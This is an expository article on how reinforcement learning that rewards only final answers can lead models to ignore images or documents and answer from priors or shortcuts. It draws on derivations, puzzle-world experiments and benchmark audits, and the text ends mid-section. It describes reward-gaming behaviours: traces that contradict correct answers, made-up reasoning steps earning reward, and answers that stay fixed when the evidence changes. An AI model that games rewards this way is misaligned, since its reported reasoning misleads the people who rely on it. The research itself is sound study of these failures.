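# Rewarding only the final answer: how reasoning training can weaken a model's use of evidence

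## Outcome rewards, shortcuts and what it means to use evidence

Reasoning models are language models that write out their working before they give an answer. Developers commonly train them by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem several times, a program scores each attempt by its final answer alone, and an update makes the successful attempts more likely. But many problems come with evidence that should determine the answer, such as a photograph, a retrieved document or the result of an action. A model can sometimes reach the right answer without using that evidence, by relying on what it learned earlier or on the wording of the question. Experiments so far have produced mixed results on whether training on final answers makes this more common.

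*Beyond Accuracy* (Zafar, Murali and Vashist, 2026) describes a model that was shown a CT scan of an abdomen and asked, "Is the liver normal?" The model discussed size, shape and density and concluded that the liver appeared normal. When the researchers replaced the scan with a chest X-ray, the model noted that a chest X-ray gives no detailed view of the liver, but it still described a liver of normal size and reached the same conclusion. A grader whose answer key reads "yes" would pass the first answer without detecting that the model gives the same one for a picture of the chest. This model had trained on medical questions without pictures. A version trained on questions with pictures changed its conclusion in this case, but it changed its answers less often than the first model across the whole set of questions.

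More than one model behaves this way. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) audited eight openly available systems and found four that use the X-ray but do not rely on it consistently. When the X-ray was replaced with one that had the opposite label, these four kept about half of the answers they had first got right, although the change made those answers wrong. The audit did not study reinforcement learning, so it does not show what causes the behaviour.

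### How outcome-reward training works

An outcome reward is a training reward that depends only on whether the final answer is correct, though some versions add a reward for the right format. *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes an open training recipe, introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) for training in which a program checks the answer. A response earns a fixed amount if the program accepts its answer and zero otherwise.

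The method became popular because it works. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) rewarded a model for correct final answers and a simple format, and deliberately left the content of its reasoning unconstrained. The model's score on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Most open reasoning models now rely on RLVR, according to *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies.

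A round of training starts with a prompt, which may include an image or a document. The model samples several responses, each with a reasoning trace (the text before the answer) and a final answer. A program extracts each final answer, compares it with the answer key and assigns a reward. Guo and colleagues sampled 16 responses to each of 32 questions before every update.

To turn rewards into an update, most of the work on this subject uses group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. GRPO compares each response with the others in its group. If the group has G responses with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of response i is

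$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

If the model gives five responses and two are correct, the rewards are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of √(0.4 × 0.6), or about 0.49. Each correct response gets an advantage of (1 − 0.4)/0.49, about +1.22, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.4)/0.49, about −0.82. Every token (a word or part of a word) in a response gets the same advantage. The update raises the probability of the tokens in the two correct responses and lowers the probability of those in the three wrong ones. The algorithm limits how far one update can go, and its original version also penalizes drifting from a reference model.

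If all five responses are correct, or all five are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. A format reward stops mattering once all five responses have the right format, because subtracting the mean removes it. One later variant, Dr. GRPO, doesn't divide by the standard deviation, which would make the two advantages +0.6 and −0.4.

What matters most here is something the formula leaves out. Say that one of the two correct responses read the answer off a diagram while the other guessed it from the wording. Both get +1.22. A response that read the diagram correctly and then slipped in a subtraction gets −0.82 on every token, including the tokens that describe the diagram. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Hallucination in Reinforcement Post-Training of Multimodal Reasoning Models*, point out that training therefore reinforces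 a correct answer even when it rests on image content that the model made up. (*DeepSeekMath* also tried process supervision, which scores the individual steps.)

### Prior, evidence and shortcuts

The evidence is the part of the input that should settle the question. The prior is what the model would answer without the evidence, based on its training and the question's wording. Nobody knows how strong the prior is in most real models, so Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues built a puzzle world where they could set its strength (*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, 2026).

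In that world a small language model learns from 9 million written-out games that, for example, a key opens a locked chest. On a normal chest the key works 80% of the time. On a few chests the rule has changed: the key never works, and a hammer does. A failed attempt produces the same message in both cases, so one failure could just be bad luck. If a share ν of chests has changed, an ideal player who has seen the key fail k times believes that this chest has changed with probability

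$$\pi(k) = \frac{\nu}{\nu + (1-\nu)\,0.2^k}$$

With ν at 5%, that belief is 21% after one failure, 57% after two and 87% after three. On the last move the hammer wins with probability π and the key with probability 0.8(1 − π), so the hammer becomes the better bet once π passes roughly 0.44, which happens at the second failure. A player who dropped the key after a single failure would be giving the evidence too much weight. Relying on the prior is therefore a fault only when the evidence is strong enough to overturn it and the answer does not change.

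A model uses evidence if its answer changes when the evidence changes in a way that matters, and stays the same when the change is irrelevant. *Same Reward, Different Skills* (Ye, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tests for both with pairs of items. In one pair, the original plot shows eight labelled points, and the question asks for the x-coordinate of the lowest one. That point, K8, is at (−1, −1). In the second plot, K8 has moved to (6, −1), and everything else, including the question, is the same. A model that uses the evidence answers −1 for the original and 6 for the second plot. Other pairs change something irrelevant to the question, so the answer should stay the same.

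A shortcut is a rule that earns reward on the training data without using evidence as intended, and fails on data without the same regularities. The idea is older than reasoning models. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) used it to connect a range of failures in neural networks. In one well-known example, a classifier detected pneumonia well on X-rays from a number of hospitals but surprisingly badly on X-rays from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan. Since some hospitals had far more pneumonia patients than others, the hospital alone predicted pneumonia reasonably well.

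Ordinary testing tends to miss this because developers usually split one collection of data at random into a training set and a test set, so the metal token appears in both. The example also shows why "does the model use the image?" is too imprecise a question, since the pneumonia classifier did use the image but relied on the wrong part. It fails the definition above in two ways, because its answer could change when only the token changes and could stay the same when the lungs change.

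### Four properties of a response

Discussions of this subject often conflate four properties, although a response can have some without the others: the answer is correct, the reasoning steps are valid, the trace and the answer agree, and the answer depends on the evidence. The invented responses below use the K8 plot to show the differences. The correct answer is −1 for the original plot and 6 for the twin. The middle columns concern the original.

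| Response to the original plot, and answer to the twin | Correct answer | Valid steps | Trace agrees with answer | Uses the evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "K8 is lowest, at (−1, −1)." Answer: −1. Twin: 6 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| "K8 is lowest, at (−1, −1)." Answer: −1. Twin: −1 again | yes | yes | yes | no |
| "K8 is lowest, at (4, −1)." Answer: −1. Twin: 6 | yes | no | no | yes |
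| "K8 is lowest, at (−2, −1)." Answer: −2. Twin: 5 | no | no | yes | yes |

An outcome reward gives the same reward for −1 in whichever row it occurs, so the model that says −1 to both plots gets full reward on the original. The answer −2 gets no reward, even though the answers in that row followed the point across the plot and were off by one grid line each time. Nobody could tell the top two rows apart from a single response, because the difference shows only when someone changes the picture.

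Real models produce such mixtures. In *Prioritizing the Best*, Jia, Zhang and Jiang (2026) show a trace that derives X = −11 but gives 10 as its final answer. The answer key also had 10, so outcome-only training would reward the trace. In their experiment, RLVR raised a vision model's average accuracy from 49.0% to 53.6%, but when they counted only correct answers that the trace supported, it rose only from 47.3% to 47.4%. Gupta and Joshi note that whether a checker is wrong to accept such responses depends partly on what the developer meant to reward.

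Agreement between a trace and its answer does not show that the model used the evidence. *Faithful GRPO* (Kancheti, Kanade and colleagues, 2026) measures this agreement separately from how accurately the trace describes the image, and states that either can occur without the other. One of the paper's models reasons towards "lamp" but answers "box", which is correct. The paper's consistency judge is a language model that reads only text, so it passes a trace that misdescribes the image as long as the answer agrees with the trace.

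A mismatch between the trace and the final answer doesn't prove that the model neglected the evidence either. In *CORA*, Cao, Lu and colleagues (2026) collected responses whose trace did not support the answer and found that the final answer was correct more often than the answer the trace implied. So the model reached its answer by some route that the trace does not record. It may have guessed from the wording, or read the image soundly and then written a muddled trace, and the mismatch alone doesn't show which.

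Even a flawless reasoning trace may have little effect on the answer. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, cut traces off at successive points and measured how much the probability of the final answer depended on the missing text. Across 40 text-only tasks, RLVR lowered this dependence on 19. On 18 tasks, the dependence was close to zero after training, meaning that the answer was effectively fixed before the trace began. Reading what a model wrote about a scan is therefore a weaker test of whether it used the scan than one might hope.

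### Three possible findings

Training on outcomes could lower a model's use of evidence relative to the base model (the model before reinforcement learning), leave it unchanged while accuracy rises, or raise it. Testing only the trained model can't show which of these happened, because a model that ignores half its images after training may have ignored more of them before.

These three cases also call for different responses. If evidence use falls, the model has lost an ability, and anyone who switches to the new version gets a model that scores higher but uses evidence less well. If evidence use stays level, nothing has been lost, but the higher score came from something other than better reading, such as cleaner calculation or better guessing. If it rises, the reward had the effect its designers hoped for.

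All three occur in experiments by Ye and colleagues, who counted a twin pair as solved only if the model got both plots right, which a model that ignores the image cannot do. They trained a vision model of 3 billion parameters on geometry problems for 400 steps, in two runs. Its benchmark accuracy rose from 17.5% to about 44%, but its score on twin pairs that ask for the position of a named point fell from 45.5% to about 41%. In runs of 100 steps at the same size, benchmark accuracy rose by 24 points and the twin-pair score by 1.8. They treat the 1.8-point rise as no change because its whole confidence interval lay within a band of five points either way that they had fixed in advance. With a model of 7 billion parameters, the twin-pair score rose by 3.5 points. When they trained that larger model on plots built so that only the image could supply the answer, its accuracy at finding a point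 from a description such as "the lowest" rose from 42.5% to 87.5%. The difference between the shorter and longer 3-billion-parameter runs can't be attributed to training length alone, because the 400-step runs also updated the part of the model that encodes images, which the shorter runs left frozen.

The chest puzzle shows a similar split under tighter control. Before reinforcement learning, the models of Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues gave the hammer a probability of 22% after one failure of a reliable key and 56% after two, almost exactly the ideal beliefs. Afterwards they gave it 10% and 77%. Both changes favour the better bet, so the reward made the models more responsive to the evidence without making them more stubborn. But when the written games showed the switch to the hammer in at most 1 of 232 such decisions, none of 90 training runs learned it at the standard budget, and training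 removed between a quarter and a half of the hammer's small initial probability. The algorithm and the reward were the same in both cases, but the models differed in how often they tried the hammer before reinforcement learning.

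## How a reward for correct answers can strengthen answers that ignore the input

An outcome reward strengthens whichever way of answering succeeds more often on the training questions, whether the model uses the evidence or its prior knowledge. The model must also try that way often enough to succeed occasionally. Both conditions follow from a short calculation.

### Two routes to an answer

Imagine a model that can answer a question in two ways. With probability q it takes the evidence route: it examines the image or document and answers from what it finds, which gives the right answer with probability a. Otherwise it takes the prior route and answers from the wording and from what it already knows, which gives the right answer with probability b. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the expected reward is

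$$J = qa + (1-q)b$$

A neural network doesn't store q directly. It computes a score z, called a logit, and converts it to a probability with q = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Training adjusts z, so the useful quantity is the change in expected reward as z changes:

$$\frac{dJ}{dz} = q(1-q)(a-b)$$

Since q(1 − q) is never negative, the sign depends only on a − b. Training raises q if the evidence route succeeds more often and lowers q if the prior route does.

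Suppose q = 0.5, a = 0.6 and b = 0.7. The model starts at 65% accuracy. Because a − b is −0.1, training lowers q, and accuracy approaches 70% as q approaches zero. A developer would see an improvement of about five percentage points.

To see where those points come from, suppose the prior route always gives the same answer to the same question, so it is right on 70% of questions and wrong on 30%. The 30% are conflict items, where the prior is wrong but the evidence supports the right answer. Suppose also that the evidence route is right 60% of the time, on conflict items and other questions alike.

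| Questions | Share | Accuracy at q = 0.5 | Accuracy as q approaches 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prior gives the right answer | 70% | 80% | 100% |
| Conflict items | 30% | 30% | 0% |
| All | 100% | 65% | 70% |

The model gains 20 points on questions it could have answered without the evidence, but loses everything it had on questions where the evidence mattered. The average accuracy in the bottom row hides this difference.

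The reward weakens the evidence route here because the model often misreads the evidence. If a were 0.8 instead of 0.6, the same reward on the same questions would push q towards 1, and accuracy on conflict items would rise from 40% to 80%.

GRPO makes this comparison within each group of responses. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) shows that GRPO strengthens any feature that is more common among a group's successful responses than among its failed ones, and weakens any feature that is more common among the failed ones. In the earlier group of five, the two correct responses each have an advantage of +1.22, and the three wrong ones each have −0.82. If one correct response and two wrong ones read the image, their advantages add up to 1.22 − 2 × 0.82, or about −0.4. The update therefore makes reading the image less likely, even though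 it led to one of the two correct answers.

*On the Mechanism of Reasoning Pattern Selection in Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Li and Zou, 2025) works out the case with any number of routes and a penalty for drifting from the starting model. If β is the strength of the penalty, the best policy multiplies each route's starting probability by e^(success rate/β) and rescales the results to sum to one. A stronger penalty makes the shift toward routes with higher success rates smaller but doesn't reverse it. In the example above, the prior route's success rate is higher by 0.1. With β = 0.05, its odds grow by a factor of e², about 7.4, and the model still takes the evidence route 12% of the time. With β = 0.001, a value the paper gives as typical, the factor is e¹⁰⁰ and the evidence route practically disappears.

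### What the two-route model leaves out

The calculation uses the same q for every question, whereas a real model can learn when to look. Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, found this kind of selection in a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on arithmetic puzzles written in invented symbols. Some puzzles ask for the result of a series of operations, which is easiest to find by working forwards. Others give the result and ask for the starting number, which is easiest to find by working backwards. After demonstrations that used the two methods at random, the model solved 47.0% of the longer puzzles. After GRPO with a reward for the final answer alone, it solved 95.7%, because it had learned which method suits which puzzle and had become better at working backwards. A model that had seen only forward solutions went from 57.0% to 58.3%.

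In the earlier example, a model that could recognise conflict items would answer the other 70% of questions from its prior and read the evidence for the rest. Its accuracy would be 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.6, or 88%, which is higher than with either method alone. An outcome reward therefore encourages a model to read the evidence selectively if there is a cue for when reading will help, but often there isn't one. For example, the two K8 plots come with the same question, so the wording gives no sign that the model's usual answer is wrong for one of them.

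A model can also learn to search the web in response to an irrelevant cue. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO on 500 factual questions, for which web search helps, and 500 mathematics problems, for which a Python interpreter helps. In one run, they put a tag in front of every factual question that made it look like an entry from a web index. The tag carried no information about whether a search was necessary. They then tested the model on school mathematics problems with and without the tag. It called web search on 40.1% of the problems with the tag and 0.9% of those without it, while its accuracy was nearly the same, at 83.0% with the tag and 84.4% without it.

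GRPO has no direct way to prevent this, because the responses it compares all come from the same prompt, which contains the tag. The comparison can show that searching helped, but not whether the model should search because the question is factual or because the tag is there.

The effect did not appear in every test, however. Yang and colleagues also used an instruction about the answer's format as a cue, and varied the share of its appearances that were with factual questions. At 80%, the cue raised searches on hard mathematics problems by 11.7 points, and at 70% it had no effect. They ran each condition only once, so the exact threshold is uncertain. Tags that suggested programming, attached to the mathematics problems, produced no comparable rise in needless Python calls. Accuracy on factual questions had climbed from about 45% to 75% during training, while accuracy on mathematics had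 barely moved. Yang and colleagues conclude that a model associates a cue with a tool only once it has learned to use that tool well. Learning to use the tool well is not enough, because the meaning of the tag also matters. Programming tags attached to the factual questions raised searches by at most 3.5 points.

The two-route calculation also treats a as fixed, although practice can raise it. Krishnamurthy and colleagues trained one model that had learned only the backward method. On long puzzles that suit this method, its accuracy rose from 38.9% to 96.0% when it practised on long puzzles, but fell to 25.6% when it practised on short ones. If practice in reading images raised a from 0.6 to above 0.7, the direction of training in the example would reverse. But a model practises a route only when it uses it. In the arithmetic experiments, the model's choice of method settled within about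 40 steps, while its skill with each method kept improving long after that. If the same timing holds for images, a model could stop reading images before it had become good at it.

Abdulsalam and colleagues tested whether outcome training teaches a model to use a shortcut that the reward doesn't penalize. They taught a small model to rewrite strings of letters by fixed rules, then rewarded it for reducing a string to a target letter. The scoring program checked that each step began where the previous one ended, but not that it followed the rules, so a made-up rewrite could earn full reward. Many strings were also too long to reduce one legal step at a time, which created an incentive to break the rules.

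GRPO kept made-up rewrites rare. The model learned to merge several legal steps into one valid step, and it solved problems within 16 attempts at difficulty levels where the starting model had solved none in 1,024. A method that imitates successful responses and discards failed ones produced many more invalid rewrites. This difference fits the rule about features, because made-up rewrites sometimes appear in successes but are more common among failures, and only GRPO uses the failures. The task has no image or document to ignore, but it clearly shows that an outcome reward can permit a shortcut without favoring it, in this case because the shortcut did worse on average than the valid steps.

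### Routes that rarely succeed

Even if the evidence route is better, a model that seldom takes it will be slow to learn it, because the gradient is proportional to q(1 − q). With a = 0.9 and b = 0.7, the gradient is 0.05 at q = 0.5 and about 0.002 at q = 0.01, about 25 times smaller.

Sampling makes matters worse. A group changes the model only if it contains both right and wrong answers. If each response is right with probability p, all G responses are right with probability p^G and all are wrong with probability (1 − p)^G, so

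$$P(\text{mixed}) = 1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

Ye and colleagues used groups of five. At p = 0.5 the formula gives 1 − 0.031 − 0.031, so about 94% of groups are mixed. At p = 0.05 about 23% are mixed, and almost all the others contain five wrong answers. Questions that a model can guess correctly half the time therefore produce about four times as many useful groups as questions that it can answer only by reading a difficult image. A single correct answer in a group of five partly compensates by getting a larger advantage, +2 instead of the +1.22 that each correct answer gets when there are two. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) puts the share of groups without any signal at 44% for groups of eight, based on logged responses.

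A mixed group may still contain no success from the evidence route, because all its correct answers may come from the prior. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, derive how often this happens. If a response is correct with probability p, and is correct by way of a particular rare route with probability τ, then a group is mixed but has no success from that route with probability

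$$(1-\tau)^G - (p-\tau)^G - (1-p)^G$$

Suppose half of all responses are correct, but only 2% are correct because the model read the image. With groups of five, the formula gives 0.904 − 0.025 − 0.031, so about 85% of groups are mixed but contain no correct answer that came from reading. Only about 9% are mixed and contain at least one. The other mixed groups raise the probability of the correct answers they contain, which lowers the probability of other responses, including successful readings that weren't sampled. In a simulation with 10,000 correct answers among 128,000 possible ones, Plyusov and colleagues found that the total probability of a correct answer rose at every group size, but at intermediate sizes it became concentrated on a small fraction of the correct answers.

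If a exceeds b, the few groups in which reading succeeds outweigh all the others on average. But a training run has a limited number of groups, and may contain too few of these to outweigh the rest.

A third way of answering can delay the evidence route further. In the simplified model of Chen, Li and Zou, a route's logit grows in proportion to its probability times the amount by which its success rate exceeds the average. Suppose a model reads the evidence 5% of the time and succeeds in 90% of those cases. It relies on the prior 25% of the time, with 70% success, and answers carelessly the rest of the time, with 10% success. Its average accuracy is 29%. The evidence route's logit grows at a rate of 0.05 × 0.61, about 0.03, and the prior route's at 0.25 × 0.41, about 0.10. The prior route's logit grows about three times as fast, even though that route succeeds less often, because the model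 uses it more. Chen, Li and Zou prove that the best route eventually dominates, but the training time in their guarantee grows faster than exponentially as that route's starting probability shrinks. The proof also assumes that success rates stay fixed, which was only sometimes true in their experiments.

### The Shortcut Screening Theorem

In *The Paradox of Outcome Optimization*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make a more general argument, which they call the Shortcut Screening Theorem. They divide an input into three parts: a causal feature C, the structure that determines the answer; a shortcut feature S, which is associated with the answer only in the training data; and noise. R is the reward, and Z is the model's internal representation of the input. The theorem rests on two assumptions.

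- On the training data, R is independent of C given S. Once the shortcut is known, the real structure adds nothing to a prediction of the reward.
- The shortcut is much easier to learn than the causal feature, in the sense that a model needs far fewer examples to learn it.

Training on outcomes therefore allows a solution Z* that is essentially a function of the shortcut S. For this solution, the conditional mutual information I(Z*; C | S) is 0, which means that once the shortcut is known, the representation provides no further information about the causal feature C.

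Most of this conclusion is already in the assumptions. The first step of the proof is that a representation built from S alone can earn nearly the full reward, which restates the first assumption. The last step is that such a representation contains no information about C beyond what S contains, which is true of any function of S, whatever the training method. Only the middle step concerns training. It is that, among solutions with similar reward, training favors the one that is easier to learn. Chen and colleagues take this step from earlier work on the simplicity bias of gradient descent and don't derive it for reinforcement learning.

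In the two-route formula, if the shortcut and the causal feature both predict the reward perfectly, then a = b and the gradient is zero, so the outcome reward pushes the model towards neither. Any push towards the shortcut must then come from the assumption that the shortcut is easier. That assumption is less secure for reasoning models than it looks, because Chen and colleagues define ease for a network that starts from random values. Reinforcement learning starts from a trained model, which may already be able to read a plot or follow a rule.

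The theorem also does not cover the worked example above. Its first assumption fails there because, with 30% conflict items, the evidence helps predict the right answer even when the prior's answer is known. The model still stops using the evidence because it reads too poorly to benefit from it.

The theorem provides a condition to check before training, namely whether the training set contains questions on which the shortcut fails. If it doesn't, more data of the same kind won't help a model that has already converged on the shortcut. Chen and colleagues derive a lower bound on such a model's error that doesn't depend on the number of examples.

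Their experiment gives models a rule in the prompt that contradicts one they have already learned well. They took 500 competition problems from the MATH dataset and had another language model rewrite each one under a changed rule, such as doing addition before multiplication. Removing the unsolvable problems left 472. They compared three models under outcome supervision and under process supervision (feedback on each step), averaging the results over five runs.

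| Model | Supervision | Ordinary problems | Changed rules | Gap in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-3B | outcome | 68.0% | 38.1% | 29.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | process | 69.9% | 58.7% | 11.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | outcome | 79.2% | 43.6% | 35.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | process | 81.1% | 73.4% | 7.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | outcome | 46.4% | 22.0% | 24.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | process | 47.8% | 36.8% | 11.0 |

The two kinds of supervision produce scores less than two points apart on ordinary problems, but 15 to 30 points apart when the rules are changed. The outcome-trained models often restated the new rule correctly but then calculated using the usual order of operations.

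This is a large difference, but it doesn't show that outcome training made the models worse at following the prompt. The paper has no scores for the models before training, so the outcome-trained models may have been just as poor then, and process supervision may have improved the others. It also doesn't describe the training problems, so the process-supervised models may have practised on changed rules. The gap for outcome training grows from 29.9 points in the 3B model to 35.6 in the 7B model, and Chen and colleagues suggest that larger models may become better at memorising shortcuts. But both models keep about the same fraction of their ordinary accuracy under changed rules, 56% and 55%, so the gap is wider mostly because the 7B model's ordinary accuracy is higher.

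Chen and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activations, using problems in which, for instance, a plus sign stands for multiplication. In outcome-trained models, the classifiers could identify the symbol from the first layer onwards, but they identified the operation it stood for at close to chance level. In process-trained models, they identified the operation much better in the deeper layers. This comparison also lacks a measurement on an untrained model, so we can't tell whether outcome training removed the information about the operation or never added it.

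### An experiment with a known prior

Unlike that comparison, the puzzle-world study by Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues tests the same models before and after reinforcement learning, and the best answer to every decision is known. The models learned from games produced by a scripted Bayesian player. This player tries the key first, and after k failures it switches to the hammer with probability π(k), the exact probability that the chest has changed. A model that learns these games perfectly therefore has exactly the right beliefs. The hammer is the normal tool for another obstacle, so the model's only reason to avoid it on a chest is the learned link between chests and keys.

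The models were small, with 10.7 million parameters in most runs. In the reinforcement learning stage, each problem had one obstacle, and the model earned a reward of 1 if it left the room within a limit of four to seven moves. Because of this limit, the choice after a few failures can be the last one that affects the reward. A standard run used 102,400 attempts.

The key opens most chests, so the models used the key in most rewarded games. One might therefore expect the reward to make them more likely to use the key in every game, whatever the input shows. The table lists the previously reported shifts in the hammer's probability alongside the chance that each tool wins on the last move. It also covers chests that change 30% of the time.

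| Situation | Hammer wins | Key wins | Hammer chosen before | Hammer chosen after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% of chests change, one failure | 21% | 63% | 22% | 10% |
| 5% of chests change, two failures | 57% | 35% | 56% | 77% |
| 30% of chests change, one failure | 68% | 25% | 67% | 84% |

In every row the models moved towards the tool that was more likely to win. Training compares the two tools in the situation the model has reached, so the argument for stubbornness fails because it counts rewards over all games. In the two-route formula, a − b is 0.21 − 0.63 after one failure and 0.57 − 0.35 after two, so the push changes direction after the second failure. For chests that change 5% of the time, the second failure raised the probability of the hammer by 34 points before training and by 67 points afterwards, so an outcome reward roughly doubled the effect of the evidence. On new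 problems, training closed between 74% and 95% of the gap in reward between the starting models and the best possible play. However, the models' probabilities no longer matched the true odds, because the reward depends on winning and not on accurate beliefs.

All of these models already tried the hammer fairly often. To make it rare, Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues replaced most of the games with those of a player who keeps using the key until it has failed four times. The best choice after two failures was still the hammer. When the written games showed the switch to the hammer in 1 of 23 decisions after two failures, 9 of 10 runs with groups of four learned to switch. When they showed it in 1 of 232 or fewer, as described earlier, training only made the hammer rarer.

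Runs near the boundary tended to learn to switch tools on all the rules or on none. The researchers tested nine rules, each with its own obstacle and usual tool. Of 210 runs, 138 learned to switch on none of the rules, 53 on all nine, and 19 on some. In one run, the model never tried the alternative tool on one of the rules during training, yet its probability of switching on that rule rose by 93 percentage points. It had evidently learned something more general, such as "if the usual tool fails, try the other one".

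Whether a run succeeds depends on how many groups contain at least one attempt that switches and wins. If qᵢ is the probability that a single attempt at problem i does so before training, N is the group size and the run presents each problem r times, the expected number of such groups is

$$D = \sum_i r\left(1-(1-q_i)^N\right)$$

A run with about 35 successful groups had an even chance of learning the switch. The chance was about one in ten with 10 such groups and about nine in ten with 80.

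This count explains why larger groups did worse on the same budget. In groups of 256, the 102,400 attempts cover only 400 chests. If 5% of chests change, only about 20 groups can contain a winning hammer. One of ten runs with this group size learned to switch. In groups of four, the same attempts cover 25,600 chests, of which about 1,280 have changed, and nine of ten runs learned to switch. When the groups of 256 were kept but the same 400 chests were presented eight times each, all ten runs learned.

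The count also changes how to interpret the earlier failures. At 1 in 232, where no run had learned the switch, Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues increased the budget four and eight times. Fifteen of 20 runs then learned it, close to the predicted 15.1. So the reward had already favoured the hammer, but the original runs were too short for the model to learn the switch. Splitting a fixed budget into several restarts made success less likely because each restart discarded the previous progress.

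Whether outcome rewards favour the prior or the evidence therefore depends on the setting. In the puzzle world, more training was enough to shift the outcome towards the evidence. In the worked example at the start of this section, more training would only increase the model's reliance on the prior, because relying on the prior earns more reward there.

The figure of 35 is specific to this puzzle world and training recipe. Across twelve changes to the recipe, counting successful groups always predicted the outcome better than counting attempts or problems. But the number of successful groups required varied, and a lower learning rate could double or triple it. The largest model had 85 million parameters, and the only evidence was the failure of the model's own actions, which is simpler than a photograph or a document.

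Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues also tried the puzzles on OLMo-3-7B, an openly available language model whose prior came from ordinary text. After one failure, the model's final version switched tools 95% of the time where its prior was weak and 74% of the time where it was strong. They could not repeat the reinforcement learning experiment with this model because it won only 60% of the normal games and lost almost all the others by giving a reply that wasn't a valid move.

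## Measuring whether an answer depends on the evidence

In the puzzle world, researchers could compare a model's choices with the exact odds after every failed key. Nobody has such odds for a photograph or an X-ray, so developers usually report accuracy on a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions. Suppose a benchmark has 100 questions about images, and 60 of them can be answered from the wording alone. A model that answers those 60 without looking at the images and fails the rest would score 60%, the same as a model that examines every image and misreads 40.

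### Benchmarks that models could answer without the image

This problem appeared early in visual question answering, the task of answering questions about pictures. In *Making the V in VQA Matter*, Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016) found that in a widely used dataset, answering "yes" to every question beginning "Do you see a" gave 87% accuracy, and "tennis" was the right answer to 41% of questions beginning "What sport is". People had written the questions while looking at the pictures, so they asked about a clock tower mostly when the picture showed one.

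Goyal and colleagues then paid workers to find, for each question, a similar picture with a different answer. For 22% of the questions, the workers found none among the 24 pictures they were offered. They had trouble, for example, finding bananas that weren't yellow. The accuracy of the best of three existing models fell from 60.4% on the original dataset to 54.2% on the balanced one. The accuracy of a model that received only the question fell from 48.2% to 41.4%, so the wording still helped predict the answer, but less than before.

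Large language models made the problem worse because they already know so much. *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* (2024) tested Google's GeminiPro on MMMU, a benchmark of college-level questions with images. GeminiPro scored 42.9% without the images, and its vision version scored 44.4% with them. Random choice would score 22.1%. Some questions in popular benchmarks contain their own answer, such as "What is the shape of the round dirt circle?" Others need only general knowledge, and models had probably memorised some from their training data. To avoid such questions, the paper introduced MMStar, a benchmark of 1,500 questions. Its designers discarded every question that more than two of eight language models could answer without the image, which cut 22,401 candidates to 11,607, and then chose the final set by hand.

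Later audits found that models could still answer many questions about images without seeing them. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) removed the images from six benchmarks and found that four leading models of 2025 kept 70–80% of their accuracy on average. One of the six was MMMU-Pro, whose designers had already filtered out questions that text-only models could solve. GPT-5.1 still answered 48% of its questions correctly without images, compared with 76% with them. Asadi and colleagues also trained a 3-billion-parameter text-only model on the questions and answers of a chest X-ray benchmark, without the X-rays. On held-out questions, it outscored every leading model they compared it with, as well as the radiologists' average.

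That last result shows that a blind test, an evaluation without the image, can underestimate how much a model could learn to answer blind. In *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a text-only model on four fifths of a benchmark's test questions and scored it on the remaining fifth, repeating this until every question had been scored. On VSI-Bench, which asks about spatial layout in videos, the blind score rose from 24.7% to 42.7%. More than half of that benchmark's counting questions have the answer "2". On MMStar the score rose by only 5.4 points. Before this training, the model had scored about the same on MMStar (24.2%) as on VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions (25.5%), so the two benchmarks would have looked equally sound in an ordinary blind test.

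Such patterns matter for training because training questions often come from the same source as the test questions. When Brown and colleagues fine-tuned a video model on 10,000 questions built from VSI-Bench's templates, its score rose by 20.4 points with the video and by 18.8 points without it. They used ordinary fine-tuning, not reinforcement learning.

### Removing or swapping the image

A more direct test is to change the evidence and see what happens to the answer. Zafar and colleagues, whose liver example appeared earlier, gave models each question three times: with its real image, a blank (uniform grey) image, and a shuffled image drawn at random from the same benchmark. Their untrained model's results on 100 questions from VQA-RAD, a radiology benchmark, illustrate four measures. It got 54 right with the real images, 44 with blank images and 45 with shuffled ones. Shuffling the images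 changed its answers to 43 questions.

The **blank drop** is the accuracy lost when the image is blank:

$$\mathrm{BD} = \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{real}} - \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{blank}}$$

The blank drop here is 54 − 44, or 10 points. The earlier MMStar paper called this difference "multi-modal gain". A large drop shows that the model needs the image, but it could need it for an irrelevant cue, such as the metal token that the pneumonia classifier relied on. The blank score also depends on the instructions. Asadi and colleagues tested GPT-5.1 without images on three benchmarks. It scored lower on all three when they told it the image was missing and asked it to guess than when they sent only the question. Two laboratories could therefore report different blank drops for the same model if they used different instructions.

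The **Visual Reliance Score** uses the shuffled image instead:

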